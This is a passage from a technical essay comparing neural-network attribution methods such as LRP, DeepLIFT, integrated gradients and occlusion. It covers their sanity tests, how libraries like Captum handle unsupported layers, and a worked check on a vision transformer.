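TSA works less well in deeper networks, where its scores shrink towards zero and often alternate in sign. On the artificial task, the average total size of an explanation fell from 0.411 with one layer to 0.011 with two and 0.001 with three. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that repeated multiplication by weights smaller than 1 causes the shrinkage. LRP avoids this because it conserves relevance, but it brings back the problem of small denominators.

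#### Explaining why an input looks unfamiliar

The heatmaps in *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2022) instead show why a detector flags an image as unlike the training data. The detector counts the spikes of each neuron in the last hidden layer and compares the counts with typical patterns for the predicted class, which come from 1,000 training images per class. It flags the image if the nearest pattern is too far away.

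The method multiplies the image's spike counts by each layer's transposed weights, back to the input layer, and sets negative results to zero. It does the same with the typical pattern, and the heatmap is the absolute difference between the two results. Suppose the last hidden layer is a single neuron with weights (1, −0.5), which fires six times for the image and typically fires twice. The two reconstructions are (6, 0) and (2, 0), so the heatmap is (4, 0). The second input scores zero because its weight is negative, even if the neuron fired so often because that input was absent.

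This resembles deconvolution without switches, except that rectification happens only once, at the end. The image affects the heatmap only through the spike counts of the last hidden layer. Martinez Seras and colleagues tested the heatmaps on handwritten digits with a small square or a zigzag line added, and report that the heatmaps met expectations. This fairly tests whether a heatmap can locate an obvious addition, but it doesn't test whether the method could explain an ordinary class score.

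In *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues also explain unfamiliar inputs without gradients. Their heatmaps can show what separates an image from any chosen class. They train each layer separately, so that neurons respond strongly to familiar data and hardly at all to anything else. This training still uses surrogate gradients (substitute slopes) within each layer, so a network can need them for training even if its heatmaps don't.

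### Methods that only query the model

Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE change the input and record the output, so they work on any of these models. LIME switches off random parts of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. KernelSHAP also fits a linear model, but with weights that make its coefficients approximate Shapley values. RISE covers the image with random masks and gives each pixel the average class score over the masks that leave it visible.

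| Method | Typical number of model calls | What it assumes instead of differentiability |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 197 for a 224 × 224 image with separate 16 × 16 patches | Removing one patch at a time reveals its importance |
| LIME | 1,000 for images, 5,000 for text and tables (software defaults) | A linear model fits well near the input |
| KernelSHAP | 2d + 2,048 masks (software default), times the number of background examples | The replacement values represent absence |
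| RISE | 4,000 for VGG-16, 8,000 for ResNet-50 (original paper) | Randomly masked images are meaningful inputs |

For 30 inputs and 100 background examples, KernelSHAP needs about 211,000 calls to the network. Jumps alone do not increase the number of calls that methods such as KernelSHAP and RISE need, because the random error of an average depends on how widely the outputs vary, not on whether they vary smoothly. For RISE with class probabilities between 0 and 1, using 4,000 masks that show each pixel half the time keeps the standard error of a pixel's score below about 0.016.

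The changes to the input must be large enough to cross the jump. If LIME changes input A only slightly, z stays above 1, all outputs are 1, and the linear model gives both inputs a score of zero, as the gradient does. Switching inputs off entirely works better. For the step unit and A, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP then all give scores of (1, 0), because the unit fires whenever x₁ is present. RISE gives (1, 0.5). The 0.5 is the average output over all masks, so a RISE score means little until it is compared with that average.

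None of these methods gives x₂ the score of −0.33 that it gets with a steep sigmoid. Removing x₂ raises z from 1.5 to 2, but the unit is already on, so its output doesn't change. Removing one input from a step unit often has no effect, so occlusion can give every input a score of zero. With weights (1, 1) and input (2, 2), the unit stays on if either input is removed, so both inputs score zero under occlusion but ½ with exact Shapley values.

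### JumpReLU in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder converts a language model's internal activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built sparse autoencoders with JumpReLU units, which output z when z exceeds a positive threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The threshold removes weak activations, which are often noise, without shrinking strong ones. Training has to use a substitute slope to learn θ, because a small change in θ almost never changes the output.

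If the example unit is a JumpReLU unit with θ = 1, its output for input A is 1.5. Gradient times input gives 2 and −0.5, which sum to the output because an active unit without a bias passes z on unchanged. IG from zero gives 0.67 and −0.17, because the slope is 0 for the first two-thirds of the path and 1 for the rest. These values sum to 0.5, which is less than the output by 1, the height of the jump. Assigning the jump in proportion to the contributions adds 1.33 and −0.33, which brings the values back to 2 and −0.5.

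The basic LRP rule gives 2 and −0.5 directly. JumpReLU suits that rule much better than a step unit because JumpReLU is monotonic, g(0) = 0, and g(z)/z is always 0 or 1. As with the step unit, this holds only if the threshold is part of the activation function and not a bias.

Researchers can often avoid the jump. To estimate how much an active feature affects the model's output, they multiply its activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. This derivative covers only the computation after the JumpReLU unit, so the feature's own jump doesn't affect it. To trace what produced the feature, they can use a circuit-tracing method that Anthropic published in 2025, which explains the feature's pre-activation instead of its output. The method holds attention patterns and normalisation constant, which makes the pre-activation a sum of contributions from earlier features.

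These calculations cover only features that are already active, and treat them as if they would stay active. Suppose a feature has θ = 1 and z = 1.05. The gradient predicts that lowering z by 0.1 will lower the feature's output by 0.1, but the feature switches off and its output falls by 1.05. At z = 0.95 the gradient is zero, although raising z by 0.1 would switch the feature on and raise its output to 1.05. Changing the activations and running the model again reveals both effects, but this takes one run for each change.

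## Does meeting a method's requirements make its heatmap accurate?

Another way to test a heatmap is to change part of the model's input and run the model again. If the heatmap is accurate, destroying the pixels it scores highest should hurt the prediction most. Researchers have mostly run such tests on networks that meet the methods' requirements, so unsupported units cannot explain a bad result.

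### Overwriting the highest-scoring regions

Samek and colleagues ranked the regions of an image by their heatmap scores, overwrote them one at a time from the top, and recorded the class score f after each step. They summarised the fall as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k = 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image with its top k regions overwritten, L is the number of steps, and the result is an average over all images. Suppose a class score starts at 10 and falls to 6 and then to 5. The AOPC is (0 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3. If another heatmap ranked the same two regions in the opposite order, the score might fall from 10 to 9 and then to 5, for an AOPC of 2.

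They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets: ILSVRC2012, which is part of ImageNet, and two scene collections, MIT Places and SUN397. They filled each 9 × 9 pixel region with random colours, and after 100 steps they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three data sets, followed by deconvolution and then sensitivity analysis. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than overwriting regions in random order, so its heatmap was worse than chance at finding the regions that mattered. This happened even though the network met the method's requirements. It consisted of convolutions, ReLU and max-pooling, so its gradients existed and were not mostly zero.

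Samek and colleagues suggest that this happened because the classifier had been trained on MIT Places, and SUN397 images lie outside what it had learned to handle. The same classifier's sensitivity heatmaps did beat random order on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it. Samek and colleagues also point out that a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in one direction, while the test makes large random changes.

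All three methods can be applied to both networks in this experiment, so it compares their accuracy but does not test the claim that LRP can be applied to a wider range of networks.

The ranking also depends on details of the test. With regions of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels, deconvolution no longer beat sensitivity analysis. Samek and colleagues attribute this to deconvolution heatmaps looking like pictures of the network's filters, which are 11 pixels wide, so that disrupting a filter's response requires destroying a fairly large region. LRP did well at every region size, but its results depended on ε, a constant introduced to prevent division by zero. ε = 100 did much better than 0.01, and in a later comparison ε = 1 did better still. With a tiny ε, the rule is nearly the same as gradient times input on these networks, apart from the normalisation layers, so part of the best version's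 lead came from the choice of ε.

LRP may also have done better because it keeps the sign of its scores. For sensitivity analysis and deconvolution, Samek and colleagues discarded the sign when they combined the three colour channels of each pixel. A region that counts strongly against the class can then rank near the top, although overwriting it would raise the class score. LRP puts such a region last. Samek and colleagues argue that the test does not favour LRP, because the test doesn't rely on conservation. That is true, but LRP could still benefit from keeping the sign, and they did not include a signed gradient method such as gradient times input.

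Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection to tests of this kind. The class score may fall simply because the network was never trained on photographs with patches of random colours. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of unnatural images, a badly behaved network and a bad heatmap method, so they relied on axioms instead.

### Heatmaps that ignore the last layers

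Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer and working back toward the first. This scrambles the class scores, so a heatmap that explains them should change. They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Guided backpropagation failed the test, as expected from Nie and colleagues' finding that it approximately recovers the input image.

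Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many other methods fail too. They used 200 ImageNet photographs and tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier with connections that skip layers. On VGG-16, one group of methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers had random weights. This group included deconvolution, guided backpropagation, excitation backpropagation and the α-β rule of LRP with its usual settings. (They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had made some guided backpropagation heatmaps look more alike than they were.)

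They then left the weights alone and explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The same group of methods again had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the others. In one example, they used the α-β rule with α = 1 and β = 0 to explain both "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. After rescaling, the total absolute difference between the two heatmaps was 0.000371.

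The cause is easiest to see for that rule, which matches excitation backpropagation when no input is negative. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below in positive shares that sum to 1. Suppose every layer has two units. The first sends shares of 0.7 and 0.3 to the two units below, and the second sends 0.4 and 0.6. If all the relevance for "cat" starts at the first unit and all the relevance for "dog" at the second, it spreads as follows:

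| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" | Difference in first unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1; 0 | 0; 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7; 0.3 | 0.4; 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.61; 0.39 | 0.52; 0.48 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.583; 0.417 | 0.556; 0.444 | 0.027 |

After ten layers the difference is about 0.000006. This is the random walk that Zhang and colleagues described, and its position after enough steps barely depends on where it started.

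Sixt and colleagues prove a general version, in which a product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1 under mild conditions. A rank-1 matrix sends every starting signal in the same direction, so the starting signal affects only the size of the result. Convolutions slow this convergence because each unit is connected only to nearby positions. To measure the convergence, Sixt and colleagues sent two random signals backward from the top of a network and compared their final directions. For all the methods that failed, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

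DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule were the exceptions. Both allow negative values, which can preserve or even increase the difference between two signals. When Sixt and colleagues stopped positive and negative relevance from influencing each other in DeepLIFT, it failed too. Allowing a few negative values isn't enough, since the α-β rule with α = 2 and β = −1 also lost the difference between signals, even though it had done well in the AOPC experiment. With α = 5 and β = −4, the loss was smaller on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisy.

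Some LRP users apply the basic rule to the fully connected layers and the α-β rule to the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights did change these combined heatmaps, but mostly by making them stronger or weaker in different parts of the image, while the fine detail stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already noticed that LRP produced almost identical heatmaps for different classes on three image classifiers. They attributed this to the pattern of active ReLUs and the max-pooling switches, which are the same for every class. I find the explanation from positive shares more convincing, because the gradient depends on the same pattern and switches but does not lose the difference between classes in the same way. Gu and colleagues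 subtracted a heatmap for all the other classes to remove what the heatmaps have in common. This makes the result more specific to a class, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the signals still converge as they pass down through the layers.

### What the randomisation test can show

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend the methods that failed the randomisation test. Several of the researchers, including Samek and Montavon, belong to the group that developed LRP. The team ran an occlusion test that replaced patches of the image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG, roughly the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation test.

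They argue that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two heatmaps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, so SSIM is close to zero too. A program that ignored the network and drew a new random heatmap each time would therefore pass with an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may be one reason why gradient methods do well.

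Their other argument is that an accurate heatmap should stay partly the same when some of the network's weights are randomised. If the lower layers compute φ(x) and the upper layers turn this into a class score g(φ(x)), then a pixel that has no effect on φ has no effect on the class score, whatever the weights in g. Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that plain areas such as a lake or grass had little relevance both before and after. In networks with skip connections, randomising one layer may change the output only slightly. On a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so the heatmaps should be similar too.

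Passing the test is therefore poor evidence of accuracy and a poor basis for ranking methods. Binder and colleagues also cite work in which IG passes the test only when its scores keep their signs, so the result can depend on how the heatmap is prepared.

The objections explain Sixt and colleagues' other results less well. Noise could account for the low SSIM of the gradient methods, but not for LRP giving practically the same heatmap for a cat and a dog. No weights were random in that comparison, and the shared lower layers would make the two heatmaps similar but hardly identical.

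The occlusion results do not contradict this. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a heatmap that marks this object will cover regions that matter to the prediction, even if it would mark the same regions for any class. Such a heatmap can show which regions support the prediction, but it cannot explain why the network predicted "cat" rather than "dog". An occlusion test that uses only the predicted class would not reveal this problem.

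Hooker and colleagues proposed a third test, ROAR, in 2018. It deletes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy it loses. According to Sixt and colleagues, IG and guided backpropagation did equally badly, and both did worse than random scores.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input should also have the same heatmaps. They call this axiom *implementation invariance* and illustrate it with f, their counterexample to deconvolution and guided backpropagation, and a second network g:

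f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks differ only in where they subtract 1. If x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) are equal. If x₁ is smaller, both networks output zero. At (3, 1) they output 1, and a calculation by hand gives these scores:

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| IG, zero baseline | 1.5; −0.5 | 1.5; −0.5 |
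| Gradient × input | 3; −1 | 3; −1 |
| DeepLIFT, zero baseline | 1.5; −0.5 | 2; −1 |
| Basic LRP rule, no share for biases | 1.5; −0.5 | 2; −1 |
| Basic LRP rule, biases receive a share | 3; −1 | 3; −1 |

DeepLIFT violates the axiom because it computes an average slope for each unit separately. In f, the outer unit's pre-activation rises from −1 at the baseline to 1, so its average slope is ½. In g, it rises from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1.

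Whether LRP violates it here depends on how it treats biases. Sundararajan and colleagues report different LRP scores for f and g, which happens if relevance is divided among the inputs alone. If biases also receive a share, LRP's basic rule equals gradient times input on any ReLU network. The gradient depends only on the function, so f and g then get the same scores.

This defence of LRP fails for other activation functions. A sigmoid unit is the same function as a rescaled tanh unit:

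σ(z) = 0.5 + 0.5·tanh(z/2)

For the example unit with weights (1, −0.5) and input B, (1, 6), the basic LRP rule gives the inputs scores of −0.06 and 0.18 when the unit is written as a sigmoid. When the same unit is written with tanh, the rule gives the inputs 0.19 and −0.57 and assigns 0.5 to the bias. Both input scores change sign, although the two versions of the unit always produce the same output. Merging a batch normalisation layer into its neighbour, or moving a step unit's threshold into its bias, can also change LRP scores without changing the output.

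Sundararajan and colleagues object that training could arrive at either version of a network by accident, so the explanation should not depend on which version results. One can reply that the wiring is part of what LRP and DeepLIFT explain. The first hidden unit outputs 3 in f and 2 in g, so the two networks reach the same answer by different steps. Someone who wants to remove or edit hidden units needs to know those steps, which the function alone doesn't determine.

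The reply is weaker when the scores are for the inputs. A person whose loan application was rejected wants to know which details affected the decision, and the position of a bias in the network is irrelevant to that. If the explanation depends on how the network is wired, a lender could also rewire it to change the stated reasons without changing any decisions. Implementation invariance therefore seems a reasonable requirement for such uses.

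Implementation invariance does not make a heatmap accurate. Sensitivity analysis satisfies it (except at kinks, where software picks the slope) and still did worse than random on SUN397. Sarpong and Commey treat implementation invariance as one axiom among several, and think that which of two conflicting heatmaps is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. Such conflicts are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

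### Comparisons across architectures

A method that is accurate on one network may be less accurate on another that also meets its requirements. AOPC is a poor way to compare accuracy across networks because it depends on the scale of the class score. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every class score, and therefore the AOPC, but doesn't change the ranking of the regions. In a smaller experiment by Samek and colleagues, AOPC rose with a network's performance as it trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They suggest that better networks have more meaningful heatmaps. But class scores often grow during training, which would raise the AOPC even if the heatmaps didn't improve.

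*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) introduces a test that can compare networks. The test divides each image into patches, deletes one patch at a time and records how much the class score drops. It then sums the heatmap scores within each patch and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the drops. Rank correlation depends only on order, so rescaling the class score doesn't change the result.

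They first train each network for another 30 epochs with one random patch missing from half of the images, so that the network is used to deleted patches. Unlike ROAR, this needs only one retrained network for all heatmap methods. It also avoids the problem that the shape of the deleted area in ROAR can reveal the class, for example when the hole is shaped like a bird. The table shows the accuracy (%) of some of their networks before and after the extra training. The last two columns are for images without the patch whose removal does the most damage.

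| Network | Intact, before | Intact, after | Patch deleted, before | Patch deleted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation or biases | 73.5 | 73.3 | 39.5 | 48.1 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 36.4 | 46.3 |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 75.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |

Extra training hardly changed accuracy on intact images but raised it a lot on images with a missing patch. This supports Sundararajan and colleagues' suspicion that accuracy drops in ordinary deletion tests partly because the altered images are unfamiliar to the network. The improvement varies between networks, so an ordinary test would also have made comparisons between them unfair.

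As the second row shows, gradient-times-input values add up to the class score in a ReLU network without biases, but removing the biases and batch normalisation to meet this requirement exactly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 2.6 points.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 attribution methods and found that changes to a network's design had consistent effects on the quality of its heatmaps. Networks built to be explainable, such as the B-cos version of ResNet-50, did significantly better than standard ones, so heatmap quality depends on the network as well as the method. They also found that signed scores often beat absolute ones, which makes it more likely that discarding signs put two of the methods in the AOPC experiment at a disadvantage.

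The reference in this benchmark is itself a heatmap, made by occlusion, so it assigns no relevance to inputs that can replace each other. A low score may therefore mean that a method measures something other than the effect of occlusion.

The benchmark also omits several methods whose range is in dispute. Its 23 methods do not include deconvolution, guided backpropagation or DeepLIFT, and its only version of LRP is for vision transformers. The ten networks whose accuracy Hesse and colleagues list include no pair that differs only in activation function. ViT-B/16 uses GELU, but it also differs from ResNet-50 in having attention and layer normalisation.

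Ancona and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the activation function in their MNIST experiment, where LRP's ε-rule failed with sigmoid and softplus units. Arras and colleagues tested two versions of LRP on language models, and which one did better depended on the architecture. A user could not have predicted the better version from the stated requirements of either.

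## How do you choose and check a method for a given network?

The choice of method depends first on how much of the model one can access, because limited access can rule out a method regardless of which units the network uses.

| What one can reach | Methods this allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE |
| Gradients with respect to the input | Sensitivity analysis, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, IG |
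| One layer's activations and the gradients there | Grad-CAM |
| The backward pass through every layer | Deconvolution, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT, LRP |
| Thresholds and leaf values of trees | TreeSHAP, GIG (which also needs gradients from any neural network in the mix) |

If a model is behind a web interface, you can usually use only the methods in the first row. If the interface returns a label without a score, the output jumps like that of a step unit, so small changes to the input will often have no effect. Achtibat and colleagues note that methods in this row use little memory, but that scoring hidden layers means repeating all the runs for each layer.

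Some methods can still fail when one has the model on one's own computer. According to the *FAQ* for Captum, Meta's library of heatmap methods for PyTorch, models compiled with PyTorch's JIT compiler don't support hooks, which Captum uses to change the backward pass. IG still works on these models, but DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and deconvolution do not. For language models, the inputs are token numbers, which have no gradient. One has to take gradients with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for it, and add up the scores within the vector.

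### Which method fits which network

In the table, "as designed" means the network meets the method's assumptions, and "modified rule" means someone has published a suitable change to the method. "No guarantee" means the method can be computed but loses its guarantee or the argument that justified it. "No" means no established version exists.

| Method | ReLU with max-pooling | ReLU without pooling | tanh or sigmoid | GELU or SiLU transformer | LSTM | Spiking or binarised | Trees mixed with a network |
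|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | as designed | as designed | as designed | as designed | as designed | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| IG | as designed | as designed | as designed | as designed | as designed | no guarantee | modified rule |
| Grad-CAM | as designed | as designed | as designed, if convolutional | modified rule | no | modified rule | no |
| Deconvolution | as designed | no guarantee | no guarantee | no | no | no | no |
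| Guided backpropagation | as designed | as designed | no guarantee | no | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT | as designed | as designed | as designed | modified rule | modified rule | no guarantee | no |
| LRP | as designed | as designed | tanh: as designed; sigmoid: no guarantee | modified rule | modified rule | no guarantee | no |
| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE | as designed | as designed | as designed | as designed | as designed | as designed | as designed |

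A method marked "as designed" for a network can still be inaccurate. Guided backpropagation has two such entries, although its heatmaps largely reproduce the image. For spiking networks, DeepLIFT and LRP scores can add up correctly even when individual scores are far too large. An ensemble made only of trees is easier to explain than a mixed one because TreeSHAP works on it as designed.

The LRP row also omits the choice of rule. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested a common recipe for ReLU image classifiers. It uses the ε-rule in the fully connected layers, the α-β rule in the convolutional layers and, near the pixels, a flat rule that divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. They measured quality as the share of positive relevance that falls inside a box around the object. To justify this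 measure, they first showed that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did. The recipe located objects better than a single rule used throughout the network.

They also warn that the α-β rule assumes positive activations. The class score can be negative, and then the rule may reverse the sign of every score in the layers below, so the rule is unsuitable for the output layer. I would use the recipe mainly for networks like VGG-16, because Sixt and colleagues found that a similar combination didn't solve the problem of class-independent heatmaps on ResNet-50.

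### What software does with an unsupported layer

PyTorch builds a model from modules, objects that each hold a layer or an activation function. A hook is code that a library attaches to a module, and PyTorch runs it whenever a signal passes through that module. Two common programming habits interfere with hooks.

Applying an activation function as a plain function call leaves no module to attach a hook to. Captum's *Deconvolution* page warns that the library does not override the gradient of a ReLU called this way. If all the ReLUs are function calls, the "deconvolution" heatmap is just the gradient. The same would happen in a GELU network, which has no ReLUs to override.

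The other habit is to use one module several times, which is harmless for ReLU in the forward pass because it has no weights. But when Captum computes DeepLIFT, it stores a module's latest input and output on the module itself, so a second use overwrites the values from the first. In the backward pass, Captum processes the later use, deletes the stored values, and then raises an error when it reaches the earlier use. The standard ResNets in torchvision reuse ReLU modules like this. Giving each use its own module avoids the error.

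Recent code for DeepLIFT in Captum also intercepts many function calls, including GELU, softmax and matrix products, although the FAQ still describes function calls as unsupported. It does not intercept SiLU or PyTorch's functions for layer normalisation and fused attention, so these keep their ordinary gradient. Captum warns on every DeepLIFT run that it is attaching hooks, but it gives no specific warning about these functions.

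LRP in Captum is stricter and raises an error for any module without a rule. The only activation functions it supports by default are ReLU and tanh, so GELU and sigmoid modules cause errors. A flattening module also causes an error, even though it only rearranges numbers. A GELU applied as a function call raises no error, because Captum checks only modules. LRP also temporarily changes the model's weights, so you can use it only on a model you are allowed to modify.

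Other libraries leave more to the user or convert the whole model:

- Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes LRP rules as hooks on modules. A layer that receives no rule therefore keeps its ordinary gradient.
- LXT's *Drop-in replacements* are functions that compute the same output as PyTorch's own but pass LRP relevance backwards. Any operation that the user forgets to replace keeps its ordinary gradient.
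- innsight's *In-depth explanation* describes an R package that rebuilds the model from a fixed list of layers. From PyTorch-style models it accepts only simple sequences of layers, and its activation functions include ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus but not GELU or SiLU.
- SHAP's DeepExplainer averages DeepLIFT-style scores over several baselines. Its 2024 releases for PyTorch warn about an unrecognised module and then use the ordinary gradient.

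| Library | Response to an unsupported operation |
|---|---|
| Captum, DeepLIFT | ordinary gradient, without a specific warning |
| Captum, LRP | error for modules; function calls escape |
| Captum, deconvolution | ordinary gradient |
| Zennit | ordinary gradient where no rule applies |
| LXT | ordinary gradient where the user replaced nothing |
| innsight | no entry in its list from which to rebuild the layer |
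| SHAP's DeepExplainer | warning, then ordinary gradient |

An error is inconvenient but safer than a silent fallback, as long as the user doesn't just bypass it. One GitHub user added three-dimensional convolutions to Captum's list of supported LRP layers. The code then ran, but the user wasn't sure the results were meaningful. They probably were, because a three-dimensional convolution is linear, like the two-dimensional one already on the list. If layer normalisation were added in the same way, the code would also run, but almost all the relevance would be lost.

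You can quickly check how any library handles an activation by testing it on a network with a single unit. This includes iNNvestigate, the Keras and TensorFlow library that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used for VGG-16. With a SiLU activation, the example unit, whose weights are (1, −0.5), outputs 1.23 for input A, (2, 1). DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero should give scores of 1.64 and −0.41, which sum to the output. If the library uses the gradient for SiLU instead, the scores will be 2.08 and −0.52, which sum to 1.56. In recent versions of Captum, writing SiLU out as z·σ(z) should fix this, since the code has rules for both the sigmoid and the product.

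### Five checks, in order

1. *List every non-linear operation.* A printout of the modules is not enough because it omits function calls, so one has to read the forward code or trace the operations. The list should include softmax, maxima, rounding, and products or divisions of two computed values. EfficientNet, for example, is an image classifier with SiLU units, but it also multiplies feature maps by sigmoid gates. If an operation has no rule, one needs to write a rule or choose another method.

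2. *Compare the sum of the scores with the stated total.* The total is the class score for LRP and the output minus the baseline output for IG and DeepLIFT. Sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and Grad-CAM have no such total to check. A DeepLIFT gap well above rounding error suggests that the software missed an operation. For IG, one can repeat the calculation with ten times as many points. If the gap shrinks, it came from approximating the integral, and if it stays, the output probably jumps somewhere along the path. For LRP, some of the gap is legitimate, because biases and ε absorb relevance. (The documentation for LRP in Captum states that the scores sum to 1, but its code multiplies them by the class score, so the class score is the total to compare with.)

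3. *Remove a few inputs and run the model again.* Good choices are a few inputs with high scores, a few with strongly negative scores and a few at random. Removing the first group should lower the class score more than removing the random one, and removing the second should raise it. If the class score moves the wrong way, the signs may be wrong, as can happen with sigmoid or non-monotonic units. It may also mean that the inputs interact, or that the altered input looks unfamiliar to the network, so it's worth trying a second replacement value. With step units, one should remove groups of inputs, because removing one often changes nothing.

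4. *Randomise the later layers.* If the heatmap hardly changes, it contains little information about what those layers do, and it can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Explaining a second class for the same input is a cheaper version of this test and leaves the weights alone. A changed heatmap proves little, because noise changes too.

5. *Recompute after rewriting the network in an equivalent form.* One can replace function calls with modules, or merge batch normalisation into the layer before it, which the "canonize" function in Julia-XAI's *API Reference* does automatically. The class scores should stay the same apart from rounding. If they do but the heatmap changes, either the software missed an operation in one version or the method depends on how the network is written. IG should not change in either case, so a change there points to a mistake in the rewriting,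 a kink on the path or low numerical precision.

Running the checks in this order saves work, because a missing rule would make the later results hard to interpret. The fifth check is worth running even if the first four find no problems, because they would not reveal that a heatmap depends on an arbitrary choice, such as whether a threshold counts as a bias.

### A worked case: a vision transformer with GELU

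ViT-B/16 turns a 224 × 224 image into 196 patch tokens, includes a "class token" with them, and adds a position vector to each token. The tokens pass through 12 blocks and a final layer normalisation, and a linear layer then computes the prediction from the class token. Each block contains two layer normalisations, one GELU layer, one softmax and two products of computed values, so with the final normalisation the network has 73 non-linear steps.

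LRP in Captum would stop with an error, because it has no rule for layer normalisation or GELU. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give a rule for each step and a small code change that implements it. Holding the attention weights fixed makes sense for a first run, because the sum is then easiest to check.

| Operation | Number | Rule for the first run | Change in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 25 | hold the denominator fixed | treat the standard deviation as a constant |
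| GELU | 12 | identity rule | compute z·Φ(z) with Φ(z) as a constant |
| Query–key product | 12 | passes no relevance | none, because the softmax output is constant |
| Softmax | 12 | passes no relevance | treat its output as a constant |
| Attention weights times values | 12 | basic rule | none, because the weights are constant |

The linear layers and additions also use the basic rule and need no change. After these changes, ordinary gradient times input gives the LRP scores. The changes do not alter the network's output, which one should confirm before computing the scores.

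#### Checking the sum

The pixel scores alone will not add up to the class score. The network also adds constants, namely the biases, the shifts in layer normalisation, the position vectors and the class token, and these receive relevance too. With the multipliers held fixed, the network is linear in the pixels and constants together, so

class score = Σ (pixel × its backward signal) + Σ (constant × its backward signal)

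up to rounding. The software already computes backward signals for the constants when it trains the network, so the second sum costs almost nothing. If the class score is 9 and the pixels receive 6, the constants must account for 3.

This check easily catches a forgotten layer normalisation. If the software differentiates through the denominator of the last layer normalisation, the scores of all the pixels and constants below it sum to almost zero, whatever the class score is. The check cannot show whether it was right to hold the attention weights fixed, because a method that gives the query and keys a share of the relevance could still produce the correct total.

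#### Choosing the final rules

A second run can replace fixed attention with AttnLRP. Because of AttnLRP's imaginary bias, the sum will no longer match, so a gap at this stage isn't a sign of a programming error. Achtibat and colleagues also recommend the γ-rule for the linear layers of vision transformers, because they saw much more noise in these heatmaps than in those of language models. The rule gives extra weight to positive weights:

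Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γ·wᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γ·wₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

For the example ReLU unit and input A, γ = 0.25 changes the scores from 2 and −0.5 to 1.88 and −0.38. But the formula can fail when inputs are negative, as many are after layer normalisation. For the input (−2, −5), the contributions are −2 and 2.5, and the unit outputs 0.5. With γ = 0.25, the contributions become −2.5 and 2.5, so the denominator, which is their sum, is zero. A safer version strengthens the contributions that have the same sign as z. This gives −2 and 3.125, and it never brings the denominator closer to zero.

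#### Testing the heatmap

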